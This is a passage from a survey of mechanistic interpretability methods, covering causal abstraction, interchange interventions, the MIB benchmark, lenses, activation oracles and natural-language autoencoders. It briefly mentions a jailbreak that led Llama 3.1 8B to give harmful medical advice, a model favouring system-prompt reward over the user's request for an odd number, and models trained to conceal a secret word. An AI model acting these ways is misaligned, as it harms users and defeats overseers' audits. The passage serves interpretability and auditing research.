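| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 13 |

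The hypothesis therefore has to hold for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs. If the network and the causal model agree on all of them, for $w$ as well as $S_1$, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general condition as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

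Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the causal model and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\omega$ translates that intervention into one on the causal model, such as "set $S_1$ to 9", and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the causal model's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating its activations must give the same result as applying the translated intervention to the causal model.

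This is a stricter standard than a probe has to meet, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. It is also stricter than getting the answers right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. Testing two intermediate variables on each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs takes 32 interventions, and the network's output differs from the causal model's prediction on six. Its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions with the predicted output, is 26/32 = 81.25%.

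Most real networks also match a causal model only in part. Geiger, Lu and their co-authors tested two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The one built on BERT, an early transformer, was right 88% of the time and partly matched a tree-shaped causal model of the logic. An older kind of recurrent network was right 46% of the time and showed no such structure. Partial matches make it useful to compare several hypotheses at once. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) scores five causal models at each layer of a GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. In one, the layer still holds three separate numbers. In three others, it has added two of the numbers, with a different pair in each model. In the last, it has added all three.

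### Mediators and the MIB benchmark

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a mediator as any intermediate unit through which an input affects the output. It can be a whole layer, an attention head, a neuron, a set of neurons or a direction that spans multiple neurons. Each kind has drawbacks. Neurons are already part of the model, but $n$ neurons form $2^n$ possible sets, and a concept may not match any of them. Directions can match concepts better, but finding them requires an extra trained component, which may introduce its own errors.

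The interchange test applies to all of them. For mediators that don't line up with neurons, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a distributed version, which translates an activation into new coordinates, swaps some of these, and translates back. Suppose two neurons jointly store the partial sum along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and some unrelated quantity along (−0.8, 0.6). In the base run the partial sum is 3 and the other quantity is 5, so the neurons read

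$$3\,(0.6, 0.8) + 5\,(-0.8, 0.6) = (-2.2,\ 5.4)$$

In the source run the values are 9 and 0, and the neurons read (5.4, 7.2). Swapping only the partial sum gives

$$9\,(0.6, 0.8) + 5\,(-0.8, 0.6) = (1.4,\ 10.2)$$

Copying the first neuron instead would give (5.4, 5.4), which would make the partial sum 7.56 and change the unrelated quantity from 5 to −1.08. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a rotation for which the swaps produce the outputs that the causal model predicts.

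Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this test into a benchmark. In one task the model adds two-digit numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes a carried digit. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1. A swap from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Other tasks look for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, or for a city's country, continent and language. This table gives the average interchange intervention accuracy across layers, in per cent:

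| Unit | Position of correct answer (Gemma 2) | City's continent (Gemma 2) | Carried digit (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 52 | 63 | 37 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 44 | 48 | 35 |

DAS did best overall, as expected, since only it uses the causal model to build its units. The other methods start from fixed units and learn only which to swap. Comparing those other methods with each other is more informative, and among them SAE features did no better than neurons. This is a poor result for SAEs, because the "neurons" include single coordinates of the residual stream, which are arbitrary in principle. But the benchmark only covers variables that the researcher has already named, so it doesn't test whether SAEs help people find properties that nobody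 thought to look for.

No method located the carried digit convincingly, and on Gemma 2 the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has separate paths for size and last digit, which is compatible with the first explanation. A low benchmark score alone therefore doesn't show whether the tool is poor or the hypothesis is wrong.

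MIB's other half compares methods for finding circuits. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's preference. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of circuit size, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at many sizes and compute the area between the resulting curve and 1, so lower is better. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave an apple to someone, and it has to supply the name "Mary". On GPT-2, random circuits scored 0.75 and the method with the best overall results scored 0.03. That method is edge attribution patching with gradients averaged over several intermediate points. A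 version that selects whole components instead of the edges between them scored 0.27, because including a component brings in all its outgoing edges.

### Encode, edit and decode

A looser kind of common test needs no causal model of the task. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues treat four tools as versions of one procedure, which encodes an activation $x$ as readable features $z$, edits a feature, and decodes the result:

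$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad z' = \mathrm{Edit}(z), \qquad \hat x' = z' D^{-1}$$

The tools differ in the matrix $D$ and in how they reverse it:

| Tool | What one feature is | How an edit returns to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The score of one token | An approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix |
| Tuned lens | The score of one token, after a learned map | An approximate inverse of both steps |
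| SAE | A learned feature, which someone must label | The SAE's decoder |
| Linear probe | The score for one chosen property | Adding a multiple of the probe's direction |

For the lenses and SAEs, the edit sets the chosen feature to a multiple $\alpha$ of the largest value in $z$. If the features are (2, 7, 1) and $\alpha$ is 1.5, editing the first gives (10.5, 7, 1), making it the largest. The same $\alpha$ can change activations by very different amounts in different tools, so Bhalla and colleagues compare tools using edits that move the activations the same distance from the originals.

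They tried this on four models with 210 open-ended prompts, such as "Check out this haiku I wrote:", and checked whether the text addressed the intended topic. For simple, concrete topics, the lenses succeeded more often than SAEs or probes. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels on SAE features and to probes that had learned accidental correlations. But the edits often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

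The comparison probably favours the lenses, because their features are tokens and the test rewards text that contains words on the topic. The test is also less demanding than an interchange intervention. If raising a "Paris" feature makes a model write about Paris, the feature can influence the output, but the model may not use it when answering a geography question. In both tests, though, SAE features have no general advantage when used to control behaviour.

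### When two explanations count as the same

A common library of hypotheses would need a rule for recognising duplicates. Two programs can be written differently but describe the same computation, or give the same answers by different methods. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this problem interpretive equivalence. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

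Nobody can list every such network, so Sun and Toneva sample them. Given models A and B, they make variants of each by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. They then check whether A's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to B's, and do the same for B. If the two models work the same way, a variant should have no advantage over the other model, and each comparison should be a coin flip. Over $n$ rounds of two comparisons, with $s$ wins for the variants, the score is

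$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With 100 rounds, 100 wins out of 200 gives a score of 1, while 130 wins gives 0.7 and 200 wins gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, turned them into transformers, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the programs sort the list first and two look for duplicates. All the models were at least 96% accurate, so their answers hardly distinguish them. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting programs and duplicate-checking programs. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier circuit studies, which had found one mechanism in GPT-2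 models and another in Pythia models.

The theory behind the method gives necessary and sufficient conditions, based on the similarity of representations, for two models to share an interpretation. This could let a researcher study Pythia-160M and apply the explanation to Pythia-2.8B, which is about 17 times as large. But two models can meet the conditions without anyone knowing what either computes, and whether they match depends on the level of detail the researcher has chosen. At a coarse level, sorting in ascending and descending order might count as the same algorithm. For the name task, the method also relied on circuits that other researchers had already found, because using it requires knowing which components researchers can safely alter.

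### From programs to weights and back

The programs in that experiment were in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to transformer operations. `Select` compares tokens and builds an attention pattern, `Aggregate` averages values according to that pattern, and `Map` applies a function at each position, as an MLP does. Two instructions are enough to count how often each token occurs:

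`same = Select(tokens, tokens, EQ)`

`count = SelectorWidth(same)`

The input 1, 2, 2 gives the counts 1, 2, 2. A count above 1 means the list has a duplicate, so it is not a rearrangement of 1, 2, 3.

RASP comes close to what a compiler engineer would want from an intermediate representation, since it has exact rules and, unlike an attribution graph, covers every input. The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into working transformer weights. Interpretability needs to do the reverse and recover programs from weights. A model could be trained to do this on examples from Tracr, which can generate any number of programs paired with their compiled weights.

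One researcher generated random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer on about 550,000 examples to recover each program from its compiled weights. When the transformer wrote whole programs unaided, it reproduced the original exactly in 26% of cases. Many of its other programs differed only in harmless ways, such as the order of independent steps. Overall, 91% of its programs ran and 73% gave the same outputs as the original. The 73% is impressive for a first attempt, but it measures only matching outputs. The sorting and counting programs show that two programs can produce the same output for every input but compute it differently, so interchange interventions would be a harder and more relevant test.

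Sutra, a newer programming language, aims for an exact match between program and network. Its values are vectors, and its programs compile into the same kind of tensor operations that neural networks use. A user can write a program, compile it, train the result on data, and write the trained parameters back into source code. Compiling that code again reproduces the trained network's behaviour to floating-point precision, so the program loses nothing, unlike a list of features. So far Sutra's developer has shown this only for specific trained parameters, as a proof of concept. An exact match also doesn't ensure that names in the code still fit. Training could turn a variable called `is_french` into a detector of legal documents, and the recompiled code would still match the network.

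None of this carries over directly to ordinary language models, for several reasons:

- Compiled weights are tidy. Tracr's matrices are mostly zeros with visible lines and triangles, and each variable has its own place. Training by gradient descent tends to spread variables over shared neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that even in a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, researchers found the expected variables only after rotating the activations.
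- The decompiler learned from compiled examples, and nobody has a comparable set of ordinary models with known source code. Even the compiled examples were a selection, because most random programs failed to compile or took too long.
- It had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated. At that ratio, a model with 8 billion parameters would need a decompiler with 8 trillion.
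- Sutra can return to source code because the network began as a Sutra program. A network trained from scratch has no such structure to return to, and an exact program for it might be little more than a list of its weights.

Networks trained to contain a known circuit offer a middle ground. MIB includes one for the name-completion task, and the best method identified the edges of its true circuit with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So when the weights come from training, methods recover the circuit incompletely even when the task is simple and the answer is known.

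### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The most damaging objection to causal abstraction is that it can succeed too easily. In the partial-sum example, a rotation was enough to find the variable, but the formal definition allows any reversible map between activations and variables, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that, under fairly mild assumptions, this freedom makes every algorithm for a task an abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

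The addition example shows roughly how this happens. Suppose the network adds $y$ and $z$ first, but its activations still contain enough detail to recover all three digits. A flexible enough map can read $x$, $y$ and $z$ from an activation, add $x$ and $y$, and output the sum as a coordinate called $S_1$. After the swap, the reverse map only has to return some activation that makes the network output 12. The intervention then succeeds even though the map, not the network, added $x$ and $y$.

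Sutter and colleagues show that researchers can train such maps in practice. They used the name-completion task and a causal model whose one variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every step, including step zero. A linear map came close to 100% only when training had finished.

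The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the model stores in other ways, but those who allow any map learn nothing from a perfect score. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to think that the model stores the variable linearly. Otherwise, they recommend some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for choosing it.

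One reply is that using only linear maps has missed little so far. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that nobody has yet found a causal variable stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way. Sutter and colleagues interpret the wider evidence differently, citing several studies of concepts that don't seem to be linear. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task themselves.

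The better reply is that the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that the map will work on examples outside its training data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the permissive definition of implementing an algorithm, but argue that a good explanation must also predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if a child compares two pairs of faces by judging whether each pair matches, the same algorithm should still work when arrows replace the faces. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

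This reply can be checked, but it weakens the original claim. Instead of saying that the network computes $x + y$ at this site, researchers can say only that this map and this hypothesis together predict the network's behaviour on inputs of this kind. A shared library of causal hypotheses would therefore have to store the map and the range of test inputs with each hypothesis. It should probably also store the score that the same kind of map gets on an untrained network, as a control.

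The problem has already arisen in MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which one team added nonlinear steps to DAS. On Llama 3.1, average accuracy in locating the variable for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%, and for its continent from 75% to about 84%. The carried digit remained as hard to find as before. Arad and colleagues warn that the more flexible of the two methods could find variables that aren't in the model, and ask for more controls. MIB's hidden test set for the name-completion task contains names absent from the public data, which makes it similar to the check that the flexible maps failed, but the team did not enter that task.

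## The case for plain language and structured records of findings

Researchers could also keep their current tools and share their findings in a form that people and AI agents can search. Two teams could use different dictionaries and causal models, as long as their records could be used to answer the same questions. Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the lack of such a form now holds the field back. They give the example of someone who wants to know which filters in an image classifier detect dogs, and what happens if those filters respond more strongly. The statistics needed to answer this already exist, but they are in the notebooks and scripts of separate studies, where nobody can query them in plain language.

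Some supporters of this view want tools that describe activations from any layer in ordinary text. Others want records that store measurements in labelled fields.

### Lenses that turn activations into tokens

The simplest readout in words is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ at every depth:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Every layer then has a ranked list of tokens, but the ranking can be wrong because the direction that represents a concept can change from layer to layer. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "French" pointed along (1, 0) in layer 5. In layer 12, "French" pointed along (0.6, 0.8) and "legal document" along (0.8, −0.6). Suppose layer 12 is the last layer, and the unembedding rows for the tokens "French" and "legal" match those two layer-12 directions. The logit lens then gives the layer-5 vector (1, 0) a score of 0.6 for "French" and 0.8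 for "legal", so it ranks "legal" first even though the vector represents "French".

The tuned lens corrects for this with its affine map for each layer:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U(W_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

If $W_\ell$ rotates (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the scores become 1 for "French" and 0 for "legal". But training optimizes the map to match the model's final prediction, so it can skip intermediate steps and show the final answer. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it does this more than the logit lens does.

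The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), measures how a small change at one layer would affect what the model says now or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

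The average covers a thousand prompts, every position $t$, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Averaging matters because the effect in a single prompt mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with its use of that concept in that prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the lens's directions connect to the weights of earlier and later layers more broadly than other directions do. They suggest that these directions act as a common format that many circuits read and write. If so, a language model already contains something like an intermediate representation, at least for part of what it computes.

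The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the plain logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not carry over, but the Jacobian lens evidently doesn't improve on the logit lens in every model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the paper's main claims and predicts that the lens will be useful mostly for generating hypotheses.

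### Asking a language model about an activation

Lenses return single tokens. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, get longer answers by letting a language model do the decoding. They copy an activation out of one prompt and into another that draws out its content, such as:

`cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?`

The activation goes in at the question mark, and the pattern leads the model to repeat whatever the activation represents. Another test used a prompt that asks for a description, with activations taken from the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

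A Patchscope has five settings: the second prompt, the position and layer where the activation is inserted, the model that reads it, and any transformation applied first. Older tools such as the logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases. Both insert the activation at the last layer, the logit lens unchanged and the tuned lens after an affine map. Without any training data, Patchscopes beat linear probes on six of twelve factual and commonsense tasks and did about as well on five others. However, ordinary language models are not trained to read activations from elsewhere, so they may lose or distort some of their content. The layers after the insertion point can also add knowledge that the activation did not contain.

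Pan and colleagues' LatentQA deals with the first problem by training the model that reads the activations. They give the target model an instruction, for example to reply with a sense of triumphant hubris, and save its activations. They then fine-tune a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as how the assistant is crafting its replies, using the instruction as the source of the correct answer.

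Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend this to a general-purpose reader. The oracle's prompt gives a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question:

`Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?`

At each placeholder, the oracle's own vector $h_i$ receives the target activation $v_i$, rescaled to the same length:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

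If $h_i$ has length 10 and $v_i$ is (3, 4), this adds (6, 8). The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations of very different sizes. Training used about a million examples, with activations taken from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. Some examples were LatentQA's questions about instructions, some were yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and the rest trained the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU. On four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat other tools that read model internals.

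| Tool | What researchers fit or train | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A ranked list of tokens |
| Tuned lens | One affine map per layer | A ranked list of tokens |
| Jacobian lens | One averaged matrix per layer | Tokens the model may say now or later |
| Patchscopes | Usually nothing | The continuation of a prompt |
| LatentQA, activation oracles | One language model | An answer to a question |
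| Natural-language autoencoder | Two language models | A description, and an activation rebuilt from it |

### Text that turns back into an activation

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor, a copy cut off after the layer in question, turns the description back into an activation. Together they minimise

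$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Each training step has four parts:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a vector.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the descriptions that gave the smallest errors.
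4. Ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's vectors closer to the real activation.

The usual score for reconstructions is the fraction of variance explained. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This loss doesn't require readable text, so both models begin with supervised training on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

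Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the closest proposal so far to a compiler's intermediate representation for an existing language model. The verbaliser is the front end, the reconstructor is the back end, and English is the common form between them. An SAE can also turn edited features back into activations, but NLAs replace its learned dictionary with what *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls "ordinary English", so there are no feature numbers to match between models.

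People can also edit the text. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference $\Delta$ to the real activation:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

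This worked about half the time, with endings such as "a ferocious mouse". This alone might show only that the vector promotes the word "mouse". A second experiment rules out that kind of explanation for a different edit. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface.

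The translation also loses information, since a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. When the researchers replaced Opus 4.6's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change. The same test worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan. Unlike a compiler, which can discard the source code after translating it, an NLA still needs the original activation.

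Each NLA also reads just one layer. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers one for layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one for layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Covering every layer would take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for the Gemma NLA took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so a 10,000-token transcript would need about 5 million tokens for a single layer. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model without retraining.

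### Shortening a model's reasoning with text edits

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tests whether edits to descriptions can change how a model reasons over a whole answer. Reasoning models often write "Wait" and recheck work that was already right. Vitenko trained a small NLA on layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. In one correct solution to a competition problem, 35 paragraphs began with a word of doubt such as "Wait" or "But". The NLA's description of the point just before each of these paragraphs ended with a prediction of what would come next, and Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continued.

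If $e_i$ is a description and $T(e_i)$ its edited version, the steering direction is the average of the 35 differences, each scaled to length 1:

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{AR}(T(e_i)) - \mathrm{AR}(e_i), \qquad N \propto \sum_{i=1}^{35} \frac{\delta_i}{\lVert \delta_i \rVert}$$

After the first 256 tokens of a new answer, the system adds $N$ at every paragraph break. The NLA no longer has to run.

On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school maths questions, answers became 45.8% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points, or about 11 questions. On the harder MATH-500, answers were 31.3% shorter and accuracy fell by 3.05 points. Fitted affine maps transferred the direction to larger Qwen3 models, including one with 235 billion parameters, and it reduced their token use by 30–35%. Similar maps let the small NLA read activations from models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. This is some evidence that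 one translator could serve several models, though all belong to the same family.

The direction suppresses useful checks along with useless ones. One of the 35 doubts had caught a real mistake, an area of 624 where the problem gave 288. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size.

The results provide less evidence about whether the descriptions were accurate. The NLA explained only 30% of the variance on reasoning text, compared with 63% on web pages and chats, and one description quoted a sentence that the solution didn't contain. Vitenko did not test whether generic text, written without looking at any activation, would produce an equally good direction. So the experiments show that people can use text to control a model, but the reconstructor may be responsible for most of the effect.

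### Records with six fields

Free text is hard to search precisely. A search engine that compares meanings may confuse "dimension 63" with "dimension 36", while one that looks for exact words may miss a filter labelled "puppy" when the user types "dog". Chouman and colleagues therefore store findings in what they call Manifestation Units. Each unit describes one component of a network, such as a filter or an attention head, in up to six fields:

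| Field | Content | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| E, entity | The component's name | What does dimension 63 do? |
| S, semantics | Concepts it responds to, with scores | Which units respond to smiling? |
| R, relations | Components that tend to be active with it, or instead of it | What correlates with dimension 47? |
| D, dynamics | Other statistics, such as its share of the variance | How large is the effect? |
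| G, guidance | Settings for an intervention | How far should I turn it up? |
| T, attention primitives | For attention heads only, scores for patterns such as copying | Does this head copy earlier tokens? |

Software fills in the fields from activations, without human labelling. For an image classifier, it measures how selectively each filter responds to each class. For GPT-2, it uses the heads' attention patterns. If a question names a component, the system looks for an exact match. Otherwise, it searches the other text fields by meaning. A language model then writes the answer from the stored values, and a final check compares any numbers in the answer with the record.

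Chouman and colleagues tested whether separating information into fields helps or whether the information alone is enough. On GPT-2 small, they measured recall at 30, the share of relevant heads that appear among the 30 retrieved. Recall was 0.411 when they kept the semantic and relational fields separate, and 0.20 to 0.22 when they divided the same text into two groups at random. Using the same text makes this a good comparison. But elsewhere the paper reports a score of 0.304 for retrieving heads at random, so the fields improve on chance by about a third, a less impressive gain than the near-doubling over random partitions.

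On a small image classifier, they also tested whether the retrieved filters controlled the output. To turn a "cat" prediction into "dog", for example, the system retrieves eight filters for dogs and multiplies their activations by 30 or more. This method changed the prediction to the intended class in 76.3% of 270 trials, compared with 6.7% for eight random filters. On images that the network had classified correctly, switching off a class's filters lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while switching off random filters lowered it by 3.6 points.

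Most of that success comes from the underlying measurements. Filters ranked by raw selectivity, with no record, flipped 58.9% of predictions. The record added 17.4 points through a rule that keeps a filter only if the target is its top class. If one filter scores 0.9 for dog and 0.7 for cat, and another scores 0.8 for horse and 0.75 for dog, the rule for "dog" keeps the first and drops the second, because the second would also have pushed the prediction towards "horse".

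Adding more fields did not improve the GPT-2 records. The combination of semantic and relational fields performed best, and the two tended to retrieve different heads. The guidance field was redundant, while the entity and dynamics fields made retrieval worse. A common record that stores everything could therefore be harder to search than a short one. The three networks were very small: a classifier with 224 filters, GPT-2 small with 144 heads, and an image generator with 512 units. Chouman and colleagues present the system as infrastructure "rather than frontier-scale validation". Its concepts come from a fixed list, such as the classifier's ten classes, so the record cannot contain a concept outside that list.

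### Labels for graphs and a place to publish them

Circuits need descriptions too, and *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling of attribution graphs. It computes two lists for each unit on each prompt, one of how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation and one of how much the unit contributed to each possible output. It then groups units whose lists are similar, whereas Birardi and Paulo sort features with fixed rules. One language model writes a label for each group, and another predicts the values in the group's lists from the label alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

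Arora and colleagues compared these machine-written labels with human ones for eight groups from the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The machine labels predicted what activates a group about as well as the human labels did (0.774 against 0.779), and predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.812 against 0.648). For the "say Austin" group, however, the human label was much better at predicting what activates it (0.665 against 0.437). Since a language model does the scoring, the test may favour labels that suit language models over those that help people. ADAG also found groups behind a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice, and steering those groups changed the behaviour.

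Neuronpedia already brings many of these outputs together on one site, with tools for search, steering, SAE evaluation and circuit tracing, as well as data exports and a programming interface. It also accepts NLAs trained by outside researchers (Neuronpedia, 2026). In its *Jacobian Lens*, visitors can explore how a Qwen model works out the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs" without writing that the animal is a spider. But the site still presents token lists, feature labels, graphs and descriptions as separate kinds of result.

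A searchable collection also needs some way to handle claims that turn out to be wrong. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind the same behaviour. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their methods had made their results impossible to compare. Until then, an outsider had no good way to choose between them.

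In a position paper, Lan and colleagues propose a platform where reviewing continues after publication. Researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms, which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Good practices would gradually become guidelines, and the system would track the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. If someone showed that a patching metric was unreliable, for example, the platform could flag every paper that had used it to identify circuits. They point to biology, where the MIAME standard sets out what researchers must report about a microarray experiment. They acknowledge that the platform would be of little use unless many researchers took part, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

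### Descriptions that repeat the prompt or invent details

A fluent description may come from the prompt and the reader's own knowledge, with little in it about the model under study. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. They compared readers that saw only activations with the same language model reading the original text. The table gives the average share of correct answers over six kinds of question:

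| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training, activations only | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes, activations only | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| No access to activations, text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. For most kinds of question, this did about as well as LatentQA. When the reader model knew facts that the target model did not, it often answered from its own knowledge. These results show that success on these benchmarks is no evidence that reader models reveal anything about the target model, though they don't rule out that reader models sometimes do.

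Defenders can point to tests in which the prompt doesn't contain the answer. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models fine-tuned to conceal a word such as "moon" or "ship". The NLA named a model's own secret word at 14–27% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%, even though every model received the same user message. Some of those positions may fall in the models' replies, where hints could reveal the word, so this is strong evidence against simple copying but weaker evidence against guessing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds a useful control by asking the target model about a fact directly, in 32 different wordings, before treating it as hidden knowledge. One such fact is the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

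Invented details are harder to deal with, because the training objective can reward them. An NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. False claims on the right subject contribute more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones, so a wrong detail can help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related gap in training, which compares each reconstruction with a single target and does not require the description to rule out other accounts.

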